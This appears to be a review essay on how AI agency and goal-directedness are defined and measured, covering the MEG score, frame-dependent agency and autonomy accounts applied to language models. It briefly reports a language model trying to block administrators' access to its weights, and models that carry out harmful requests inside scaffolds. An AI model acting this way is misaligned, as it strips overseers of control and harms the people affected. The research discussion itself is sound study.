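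The observer must also decide in advance how much weight to give each description. A natural choice is to give shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for every extra bit. But a device program can contain a general routine for working out the best way to reach any goal. Describing an agent as a device then never adds more than the length of that routine, which limits how much more probable the agent hypothesis can become than the device hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs as well, but they accept that the result is a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's physical workings are consistent with its having beliefs and acting optimally on them, which avoids the need to compare descriptions.

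On the predictive view, a system that cannot adapt can still be an agent. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which can play the board game Go well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts a great deal. The causal view usually excludes frozen networks, such as the chess policy that keeps giving checkmate after the rules change so that checkmate loses. Someone who holds the predictive view can say that the policy wanted checkmate all along, rather than victory, and still predict its moves. Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

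### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a graded score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it acts at random. MacDermott and colleagues also wanted to avoid the arbitrary labelling of certain variables as mechanisms, which the procedure in *Discovering Agents* requires. They show that this procedure finds an agent in a causal model of a mouse with those labels, but misses it in essentially the same model without them.

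To score a system, an evaluator needs to predict how it would behave if it were pursuing the goal. A mouse can want cheese and still make mistakes, so the prediction shouldn't assume perfect pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of skill, measured by the expected utility that a policy could achieve. At each level, they take the policy with the highest entropy, a measure of randomness. This policy does exactly that well at the goal and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible, so it adds no further assumptions about how the system behaves.

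For a single choice, all these policies have the same form:

P(action) = exp(β × expected utility of that action) ÷ sum of exp(β × expected utility) over all available actions

β is the rationality parameter. When β is zero, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the policy picks the best action more reliably, while a negative β makes worse actions more likely. When a task has several steps, the expected utility of an action includes the value of later steps, assuming the system chooses its later actions with the same β.

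The score of an observed policy π is then

MEG(π) = the maximum, over all policies π* in the set, of E[ Σ ( log π*(action) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E is the average over the situations and actions that arise when the system follows π. A common measure of a prediction's accuracy is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. This is zero when that probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls.

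MacDermott and colleagues use a mouse that, unlike the one on the ice, can see where the cheese is and always lands where it steps. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Getting it is worth +1 and missing it −1, and the mouse heads towards it 80 per cent of the time. The policy that predicts this best has β = log 2, because e to the power of log 2 is 2, e to the power of −log 2 is 0.5, and 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. Its average accuracy is

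0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

A fifty-fifty prediction scores log 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If the mouse never misses, setting β to infinity predicts its behaviour perfectly. That prediction scores log 1, or 0, so the MEG is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

The score can be read as the amount of evidence for the goal over chance. Ten independent trips by the 80 per cent mouse would typically favour the goal by about seven to one, and ten by the perfect mouse by 1,024 to one. Larger tasks offer more opportunities to collect evidence, so the maximum score rises with the number of decisions and the number of options in each, and raw scores from tasks of different sizes are hard to compare. The score is zero for a goal that the system cannot affect. If a mouse has no influence on the weather, all its policies do equally well at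 producing sunshine, so the only policy in the set is the completely random one.

### Why scale and sign make no difference

Utility functions have no natural unit. Doubling the values of cheese and no cheese to +2 and −2 would not change which outcome the mouse favours, or by how much relative to anything else, so a sensible measure should not change either. With a simpler method that fixed β at 1, the accuracy of the predictions for the perfect mouse would rise from −0.13 to −0.018 when the values doubled, making the mouse seem more devoted to the same goal. MEG avoids this problem because doubling the utility function doubles the expected utility of every policy, so the most random policy at each level stays the same and β halves to compensate.

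Multiplying the utility function by −1 also leaves the set of policies unchanged, since the set includes policies that do worse than chance. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time therefore has a MEG of 0.19 too, with β = −log 2. To avoid the cheese so reliably, the mouse must respond to the cheese's location, and its record is as unlikely to be an accident as that of a mouse that reaches the cheese equally often. It also behaves as one would expect of a mouse that dislikes cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score could be made negative when a policy does worse than chance, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity. Evaluators who want to know whether a system serves a goal or works against it must therefore check the sign of β as well as the score.

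Often nobody knows what a system's goal might be. A recommender, for example, could be trying to shift its users' preferences in a direction its critics have not guessed. An evaluator can then choose target variables, such as those preferences, and take the highest MEG across all utility functions defined on them. This is easy for the mouse, because a utility function over cheese and no cheese can only rank cheese above, below or equal to no cheese.

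### When a means looks like an end

An agent with a distant goal usually has to bring about something else first. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if certain intermediate variables account for every statistical link between a system's decisions and a target, whether causal or not, then the system's MEG for those variables is at least as high as its MEG for the target. They call these intermediate variables pseudo-terminal goals, because the system appears to pursue them for their own sake.

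Suppose the mouse has young, which eat with probability 0.9 if it brings home cheese and 0.2 if it doesn't, and its choices affect whether they eat only through the cheese. An evaluator who gave fed young a value of 1 and hungry young 0 could instead give cheese a value of 0.9 and no cheese 0.2. Every policy has the same expected utility under both schemes, so both lead to the same predictions. The evaluator can also try other utility functions over cheese, some of which may predict better, so the score for cheese can't be lower than the score for fed young.

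Evaluators using this measure need not wait for a long-term plan to play out because, as MacDermott and colleagues observe, an agent that is goal-directed about next week must also be goal-directed about tomorrow. The corresponding weakness is that a high score does not show whether the agent pursues a goal as a means or as an end. Kenton and colleagues devised a test that can distinguish the two.

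The perfect mouse shows why the condition about other links matters. It goes left half the time and right half the time, depending on where it sees the cheese. If an evaluator considers only utility functions over the mouse's final position, no preference for left or right predicts its moves better than chance, so its MEG is zero. The mouse's position is a means to the cheese, but the theorem does not apply because the cheese's location influences both which way the mouse goes and whether going that way succeeds.

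### The score in a cliff-top grid

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff squares between them. On each move, wind has a 0.3 chance of blowing it one square further up, towards the cliff. It gets 10 points for being in the goal square, loses 10 for a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else.

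One experiment mixed an increasing share of errors into the policy. The score for the true reward fell from 2.4 at an error rate of 0.1 to 0.95 at 0.3 and 0.20 at 0.5, and was close to zero from 0.6 upwards. The score for an unknown utility function, searched for with a small neural network, fell from 26.1 at an error rate of 0.1 to 0.09 at 0.9, so a nearly random policy does not seem to pursue any goal.

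The drop from 37.8 for the policy without errors to 2.4 probably reflects the kind of mistake that MEG allows for. A policy with a high β makes minor errors more often than serious ones, but these policies erred regardless of the consequences, even beside the cliff. Such errors are to be expected only if β is low, and a policy with a low β is hard to tell from chance. A capable system that occasionally malfunctions could therefore get a misleadingly low score.

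Another experiment extended the goal from one square to as many as four, making it easier to reach, and scored the best policy for each version.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for an unknown utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward fell by about half overall, despite a small rise at the last step. Doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit when many policies would do well. The score for an unknown utility function stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as it would if its utility function rewarded only those squares. This score is 34.3 in the top row but should in theory be at least 37.8, since the true reward is one of the utility functions that could explain the behaviour. A neural network may miss the best explanation,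 so its result is only a lower bound.

### What limits prediction from behaviour

CliffWorld has forty squares, and MacDermott and colleagues concede that the computation may be intractable in much larger settings. Evaluators must also be able to run different policies in the environment, so recordings of a system at work are not enough. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried a less computationally demanding method. They compare the probability of getting a policy by picking a reward at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it with the probability of getting the same policy by picking one at random. A trained classifier estimates the ratio.

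In small artificial worlds, the classifier relied most on whether a policy kept the agent in place, which goal-directed policies did less often. Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B, giving some a training signal from every piece of text and others a signal from only one piece per sequence. A classifier that read the models' internal activity could distinguish the two groups, even on a different set of maths problems. This is evidence that this classifier can recognise how a model was trained, but the link to pursuing a goal depends on an analogy between sparse training signals and distant rewards.

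A more basic difficulty is choosing which variables to score. If they are the system's own actions, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score, because a utility function can always assign its highest value to exactly what the system does. Dennett's lectern illustrates the same problem, which is why MacDermott and colleagues expect little insight from scoring a language model on the text it produces. For the language model that runs the boiler, an evaluator would learn more by scoring the room temperature or the electricity bill. Leaving out the variable that the system is really pursuing makes the score misleadingly low, so MacDermott and colleagues treat a low MEG as a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, not as evidence against it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes such problems as grounds for doubting that goal-directedness can be measured objectively.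 *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) takes another approach and judges models relative to their capabilities.

MEG also depends on the situations the system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores, because that move can lead them into different parts of the environment. A utility function may predict behaviour well in familiar situations only because it coincides with the real goal there, and then fail elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring MEG after deliberately changing the environment, which would bring their method closer to the causal one.

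Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that even a perfect observer can face this problem. They imagine a medical AI that knows treatment A succeeds for 40 per cent of its current patients and treatment B for 60 per cent, so it prefers B. Now it must treat people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. The researchers construct two sets of beliefs that agree completely about the current patients. Under the first, B would succeed for 80 per cent of the new patients and A for 20 per cent, while under the second, A would succeed for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent. An observer could watch the AI treat its current patients indefinitely and still not know which treatment it will choose for the new ones.

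An observer can sometimes rule out at least one decision an AI might make in a new situation, and Bellot and colleagues derive a condition for when this is possible that can be checked from the AI's behaviour. The condition is easier to satisfy if the new circumstances were already common in the data, and observing the AI in several environments also helps. But if the AI learns only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision from its past behaviour. These results assume that the AI chooses optimally by its own beliefs, so a less consistent system would be even harder to predict.

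Dennett requires an agent's behaviour to be "reliably and voluminously predictable", which could mean in familiar circumstances only or in new ones too. On the first reading, many systems qualify, but their apparent goals may partly be a product of those circumstances. On the second, an observer will sometimes have to look inside the system. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that examining a network's internal workings could identify goals more robustly, but they considered the methods for doing so too immature.

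Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined evidence from a model's behaviour with evidence from its internal activity. They asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a grid, and in some grids they left a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards it. A utility function with a small bonus for keys would probably predict those moves better than the assigned goal alone. The moves alone are not enough to tell whether the model was attracted to keys as such or wrongly expected to need one. Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to recover a rough map from the model's internal activity in ordinary grids. The map included the positions of the agent and the goal, and the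 model's moves were broadly consistent with it. An evaluator can use such a map to judge a move by where the model took the goal to be, and so begin to separate a mistaken belief from a different goal.

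## The view that agency depends on the observer's choices

Dennett let observers choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but he held that how well it works does not depend on their choice. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) leave more to the observer in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that an observer can determine whether a system is an agent only after making several choices that the system itself does not settle, which together form a reference frame.

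Abel and colleagues describe agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and they take four conditions for it largely from earlier work by Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent must have a boundary between itself and its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue it. Abel and colleagues argue that each condition depends on a choice made by the observer.

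### Four conditions and the choices behind them

The boundary comes first because the other conditions concern whatever lies inside it. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick that a person is holding can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. The same problem arises with learning programs, where an observer could draw the boundary around the whole neural network, including its random number generator, or only around the last few layers. This choice can change which policy is best, because an agent that consists of the last layers receives only what the earlier ones pass on.

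To be the source of its action, a system must produce the action itself instead of being moved by something outside it. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. The causal test in *Discovering Agents* could decide harder cases, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that its result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If their model of the mouse on the ice left out whether the mouse gets the cheese, the test would identify the mouse's position as its goal.

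Even the number of agents can depend on the choice of model. In a common design for learning programs, a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose actions. If the model includes the critic's predictions, the procedure identifies two agents, an actor that aims to follow the predictions and a critic that aims to make them accurate. A coarser model that omits the predictions contains only one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate.

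The third condition, having a goal, is too easy to meet. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues support this point with a result from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from a system's behaviour what reward it is maximising. A reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour, because every policy then earns the same total and is therefore optimal. To rule out such answers, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simpler reward functions. Abel and colleagues count that principle as part of the frame.

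The zero reward function fits every behaviour, so it cannot predict any particular one. It therefore scores zero on MEG, the goal-directedness measure of MacDermott and colleagues, which counts only predictions that beat chance. Abel and colleagues would point out that requiring predictions is also a choice of standard. But scientists also require predictions from hypotheses about planets and diseases, so this choice does not make agency any more observer-dependent than those subjects.

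A program that brakes at red lights and drives on at green ones adapts in the sense that its output changes with its input, but not in the sense of changing the rule it applies. Abel and several co-authors proved in 2023 that whether any policy counts as adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour the observer treats as meaningful. The same ambiguity arises when a language model reads a notice that a boiler switch has been reversed and starts sending the opposite commands.

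### The missing cheese, the black hole and the second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* by looking for cases that existing measures handle badly. They mainly criticize MEG.

Rajcic and Søgaard first remove the cheese from the mouse's grid. Every strategy is then equally good at obtaining cheese, so random wandering looks the same as optimal pursuit. They conclude that any agent would count as directed towards anything it cannot influence. MacDermott and colleagues rule this out with a theorem that MEG is zero wherever a system's decisions have no causal influence on the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is then also the highest score any behaviour could get, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. That is true, but it does not count against MEG, because a score of zero means that none of the behaviours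 gives any evidence of pursuing cheese.

The example reveals a limitation of MEG. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of an empty grid seems to want cheese, but MEG cannot detect this unless there is cheese in the grid.

In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the theorem covers this case, because the mouse's moves do have effects, though none that change its final utility. Whether the theorem applies may depend on how one draws the causal model, but the score can be worked out from the definition of MEG alone. If falling into the black hole is worth 1, both moves are worth 1, so knowing the goal doesn't help predict the mouse's move better than chance, and the score is zero.

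Their problem about detail is harder to answer. However precisely someone states the mouse's goal, we can ask whether it includes a further condition. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese or any cheese? Would it settle for cream cheese, or for cheese it could eat only tomorrow? If all the cheese in the grid is cheddar, a utility function that rewards cheese and one that rewards cheddar assign the same value to every outcome, so MEG can't distinguish them. An experimenter can add some brie, but no finite series of experiments will settle every such question.

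This is a good reason to doubt that a system's goal has one correct description, but a weaker reason to doubt that the system has a goal, since the mouse heads for the cheddar under either description. People's goals are imprecise in the same way. The imprecision matters more for AI safety, where evaluators need to know what a system will do in new circumstances. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a language model that tries to block administrators' access to its weights. The model could be protecting itself or only trying to finish its current task, and these goals would lead to different behaviour once the task was over.

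The final example adds a second mouse. Each mouse can smell the cheese and see the other's decision, and they move at the same time. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop and the usual way of calculating probabilities fails. If one mouse sees its rival walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory offers methods for such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

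Part of this difficulty comes from the set-up, because two mice that move simultaneously can't each see the other's move before choosing. If each saw only the other's previous move, the loop would disappear, though each would still have to reason about the other's reasoning. In any case, something can be very hard to calculate without depending on the observer. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves note that a failure to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

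### Why looking inside may not settle it

Rajcic and Søgaard object to the obvious response, which is to search for the goal inside the system. They argue that different systems can pursue the same goal through very different internal workings, so a probe that detects a goal in one may miss it in another. They also argue that a goal can depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse might be searching for cheese even though it represents the cheese only as something yellow.

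They tested the first objection by training up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and using a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about agents, because the networks only sorted data points, and it concerns comparisons of raw weights across many networks. Arghal and colleagues had more success with probes of a single language model's internal activity. Someone must still decide what to look for, so probing reduces the observer's role but doesn't remove it.

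### One language-model system with four boundaries

The choice of boundary matters most for systems built on language models. Suppose again that someone has reversed the boiler switch and left a notice saying so. The table applies the causal test to four candidates for the agent in charge of the boiler.

| Boundary | What prompts it to act | Response to the rewiring | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Text from outside | None, since the same text still leads to the same commands | Not an agent |
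| The character in one conversation | The scaffold's hourly message | Reverses its commands after reading the notice | An agent while the conversation lasts |
| The model with its scaffold | Its own hourly loop | Reverses its commands and saves a note for later weeks | A lasting agent |
| The training process | Its own schedule of trials | Produces new weights that send the opposite commands | An agent, though it plays no part on a given night |

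The second column shows that the source of action also depends on where the boundary is drawn. The hourly loop triggers the character from outside, but the loop is part of the scaffolded system, so that system starts its own actions. Goals can also differ, since the character may be trying to keep the house warm, as instructed, while the training process favours whatever earns high ratings from users.

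Philosophers have argued that a model's weights are a poor candidate for the agent. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the objections, including that a model doesn't change during a conversation and that it behaves too differently across contexts for one set of beliefs and desires to describe it. Hardware is also a poor candidate, because servers in different states may process successive messages in one conversation, and a single chip handles many conversations at once. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the "quasi-agents" people talk to are threads of conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) argue that the characters in such conversations are real and not merely projected by users.

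A conversation may contain more than one character. Beckmann and Butlin gave the language model Qwen 3 32B a conversation that had gradually led it to speak as a conscious being. They then altered the stored internal activity from the model's earlier turns but left the text unchanged. When they asked ten times who it was, the original version always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered version always called itself a "language model". The character therefore depends partly on internal states that the transcript does not show. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the view that when the character changes, one mind replaces another, even within a single conversation.

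Engineers more often draw the boundary around the model and its scaffold, but they disagree about what the scaffold includes. In *SIA* (2026), a study of agents that improve themselves, the agent includes the code that handles its tools and the grader that scores its answers. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) treats tools as part of the environment. Whether the grader counts as part of the agent determines whether the system contains the standard for its own success or receives it from outside.

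The scaffold can greatly affect what a system achieves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, cite an experiment in which a simple scaffold raised a model's success rate at an arithmetic puzzle from about 7 per cent to as much as 74 per cent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes more generally that such a score cannot be attributed to the weights alone.

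### Whether the choice of frame is arbitrary

The four verdicts in the table are compatible because they concern four different things, just as a company can be solvent while one of its subsidiaries is bankrupt. Once someone has fixed the boundary and the test, whether the commands reverse is a matter of fact. Abel and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They grant that choosing a boundary may amount to choosing which system to discuss, but say their case also rests on the other three conditions.

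For those conditions, they show that observers must make choices, but not that the choices are arbitrary. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames, and a formal proof, to later work. Without that definition, it is unclear which frames are allowed. If any frame is allowed, almost every property depends on a frame, since even a lukewarm bath is hot by some standard. If only reasonable frames are allowed, someone still has to show that verdicts about agency vary among them. The verdict on a rock may not vary, because a rock fails under any frame that requires adaptation or useful predictions. But the verdict on a language model does vary among the boundaries that serious researchers use.

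Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, but they ask which principles for choosing a frame are defensible and suggest predictive power as one candidate. Kenton and colleagues offer practical rules for choosing variables. For example, an experimenter should be able to measure and change each variable, and no variable's value should logically exclude another's. These rules eliminate many frames but still permit describing the actor and critic as either one agent or two.

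*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agents relative to stated choices of boundary, scale and time span, and denies that this makes agency "an arbitrary observer effect". It compares systems only when these choices match. Speed also depends on a choice, the reference frame, but physicists have exact rules for converting it from one frame to another. Nobody has such rules for agency, so we may learn little about one boundary from a finding about another. Even Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in appropriate settings.

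Safety researchers can draw the wrong conclusions when they switch frames without noticing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise tests in which researchers ask a bare language model what it would do in a described situation and treat the answer as evidence about agents built on that model. The bare model typically gets a short description and picks from a few options, whereas an agent must find the relevant facts in a stream of messages and files and act over many steps. In studies they cite, models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out when working inside a scaffold.

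## The view that an agent must have ends of its own

Abel and colleagues took most of their conditions for agency from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), which reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. *Defining Agency* argues that an agent must set its own boundary and have goals whether or not anyone attributes them to it, so a system that needs an observer to specify its boundary and goals is not an agent.

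A slow clock is a problem for its owner but not for the clock, because accuracy is the owner's standard. The same is true of the heating controller that plans with its manufacturer's utility function. A cold house counts as a failure only by the manufacturer's formula, and if someone reversed the sign in that formula, the controller would keep the house cold just as efficiently. On this view, the controller is a sophisticated tool, and the agents are the people whose goals it serves. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers should not treat a system that merely optimises an externally fixed function as a model of agency.

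### Boundary, source and norm

Barandiaran and colleagues compared definitions of agency from AI, robotics and biology and found that they share a core idea, that an agent does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. They derived three conditions for agency from this idea.

**Individuality.** An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. This argument shows that some agents must mark themselves off, but not that all must.

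**Interactional asymmetry.** An agent must be the source of what it does. Supplying the energy can't be the test, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor can physical influence during the event, since someone who dives off a cliff falls in much the same way as someone who slips. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead for control over the conditions of the interaction:

dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E), under conditions Q

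Δp = H(S), for some conditions p within Q, over a limited time

S is the state of the system and E the state of its surroundings. The first line is symmetrical because S and E affect each other. The second line breaks the symmetry because the system changes some of the conditions under which the two interact. The diver does this when she uses her leg muscles to jump off the ground, after which gravity pulls her down.

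**Normativity** requires a system to be guided by a norm, such as a goal, that comes from the system itself. A norm is something the system can fail to meet, as when an animal fails to find food. A planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity, so that law is not a norm in this sense. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's own body, but they aren't actions, because they serve no goal.

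Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual | Source of the interaction | Own norm | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

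These judgments apply to particular interactions. The kitten is not the agent of its own warming, but it may be an agent a minute later when it chases a ball of wool.

### Why living things are the model case

A bacterium's metabolism produces the molecules that keep it going and the membrane that holds them together. Each process in this network depends on at least one other and supports at least one other, and would run down in isolation. The network therefore determines what belongs to the bacterium. Sugar in the surrounding water does not belong to it, because the sugar supports the network without depending on it.

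The network will also fall apart unless the bacterium keeps acting to maintain it. Barandiaran and colleagues call this precariousness, and they argue that it is the source of norms. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, regardless of what any biologist thinks. When the bacterium swims towards sugar, it acts on a standard that its own organisation created. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that for metabolism "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

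Life is sufficient for agency on this account, but not necessary. Barandiaran and colleagues expect to find the same kind of organisation in habits, patterns of brain activity and social life. A habit survives only if someone keeps acting on it, and a person's habits support one another. This extension answers the objection that people sometimes risk their lives for a cause, since the norm they follow may protect who they are instead of their bodies. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces this organisation from the simplest protocells to human autonomy.

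The account still depends partly on the observer. Barandiaran and colleagues conceded that modellers can often choose whether to treat something as a condition of the interaction or as an ordinary variable, and the test for asymmetry depends on that choice. They hoped for a definition that someone could apply almost automatically to a model with unlabelled variables, but acknowledged that theirs was not yet complete.

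### Where language models fail the conditions

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to language models such as those behind ChatGPT. They grant that functionalists will find it hard to deny that these models are agents. A model can infer from a forecast of rain that someone should take an umbrella, and on one influential functionalist view, drawing such inferences is what minds do. Barandiaran and Almendros reject that view because it doesn't distinguish actions from mere outputs.

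They find that language models fail the individuality condition. People build, power and maintain the models, and nothing a model writes helps keep it in existence. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text being processed, the network's operations or the hardware. The models also fail the normativity condition, because engineers define the error that training reduces, and nothing is at stake for the model in reducing it.

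A language model partly meets the asymmetry condition. A prompt starts the model, but everything it writes becomes part of its next input, and a scaffold with memory and tools strengthens this loop. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and directs himself with notes and photographs. They conclude that a language model is an automaton. It can carry out long sequences of operations without supervision, but the purposes in its output come from the human texts and ratings used to train it.

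Part of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to check. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.5 usually noticed the undisclosed change and revised its strategy. Their main argument still holds, because the agent's strategy had failed only by the standard of a task researchers had assigned.

### Autonomy in means and autonomy in ends

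A system has autonomy in means if it decides how to achieve a goal, and autonomy in ends if it also decides what the goal is. Engineers who call a car autonomous are referring to autonomy in means, since the car chooses its lane and speed while the passenger chooses the destination. Philosophers are usually referring to autonomy in ends. *Fully Autonomous AI* describes their notion as the capacity to "give oneself the law". Functional agency, as Miehling and colleagues define it, requires only autonomy in means.

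*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) uses the example of a Mars rover, which does astonishing things by itself but does not decide whether to explore. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, also does not decide whether to predict them.

Subgoals blur the distinction between means and ends, because a goal can be a means to a larger goal and also the end that smaller steps serve. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* describes Voyager as setting its own goals in Minecraft. Whether that is autonomy in ends depends on whether those goals serve a further aim that its designers supplied.

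Many writers on AI think that no rational machine would change its final goal, because doing so would make the current goal less likely to be achieved. *Fully Autonomous AI* argues that this reasoning rests on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are. Even if the reasoning is correct, it applies only to changes the machine chooses, and further training could still give the machine a new goal.

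Those who require more than autonomy in means disagree about what makes an end a system's own. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require an agent's behaviour to reflect what it has experienced and learned as an individual, though it need not be alive or conscious. Single-celled organisms fail this test because their reactions seem to depend entirely on what kind of organism they are. Barandiaran and colleagues, however, treat a bacterium as a paradigm example of an agent. A language-model agent with a long memory has an individual history that affects what it does but, unlike a bacterium, has nothing like a metabolism to maintain. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, but thought that adding memory, planning and specialised tools might produce one.

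### Wantons and reflection

Someone might also make an end their own by endorsing it. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished ordinary desires from second-order desires, which are desires about desires. *Frankfurt's Theory* retells his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and wants to know what craving a drug feels like. She wants to have the desire but doesn't want it to make her take the drug. If she also wanted the desire to move her to act, she would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

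Frankfurt calls a being with no second-order volitions a wanton. An unwilling addict takes the drug while wishing that his desire to abstain would win. A wanton addict may have both desires, but he does not care which wins. He may still be clever and careful about getting the drug, so a wanton can have full autonomy in means.

The heating controller with the manufacturer's formula resembles a wanton, since it plans well but has no attitude towards the formula. The controller whose neural network learned a trade-off between warmth and money that nobody specified also resembles one, because it forms preferences but doesn't evaluate them. A system can therefore be preference-forming without reflecting on its preferences.

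*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* distinguishes three grades of agency. An intentional agent has states that represent how things are (beliefs), how they ought to be (desires) and what to do (intentions), and these together produce its behaviour. A reflective agent can also accept or reject these states. A rational agent can ask whether they are justified, and adopt principles as rules of conduct. The report suggests that desires become "ours" in a new sense when we endorse them on reflection.

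These demands match the four levels only roughly:

| Demand | Nearest level |
|---|---|
| Autonomy in means | Goal-directed |
| Intentional agency | Goal-directed |
| Autonomy in ends | Preference-forming |
| Reflective agency | Preference-forming, or self-modifying if rejecting a desire lastingly changes it |
| Rational agency | The same, with reasons guiding the change |
| Norms that come from self-maintenance | None |

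The last row has no match because even a reactive system can meet its requirement. A bacterium that swims towards sugar by a largely fixed rule, without comparing outcomes, can still be following a norm of its own.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* describes language agents as a significant step towards these kinds of agency but does not claim that the agents have them. Evidence about reflection is especially thin. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, knew of no test of whether an AI system can evaluate its own goals and change them as a result. Researchers had found weaker abilities, such as that of language models fine-tuned on risky decisions to describe their own taste for risk, although the training data never described it. A wanton could do the same, because describing a desire does not require endorsing or rejecting it.

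Reflection is also an imperfect test of whether a goal is an agent's own, because a manufacturer could train a language model to approve of whatever goal it had been given. The approval would then be as much a product of the manufacturer's choices as the goal was. Requiring the model to endorse its approval as well doesn't solve the problem, since the manufacturer could train that endorsement too.

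### Human ends also come from somewhere

Functionalists can reply that people didn't choose their basic ends either. Evolution gave us hunger and the desire for company, and upbringing gave many of us our honesty or our religion. If acting on ends supplied by something else isn't enough for agency, then humans may not be agents.

One answer is that evolution is not a person and has no purposes for us to serve. That may work for hunger, but not for upbringing, because parents and teachers often instil values on purpose. Barandiaran and colleagues give a better answer, accepting that norms can come from society provided the individual internalises them, acts on them and is affected by success or failure. Barandiaran and Almendros also allow that an autonomous agent can make external norms its own. Their objection to language models is therefore more about what keeps an end in place now than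 about where it came from.

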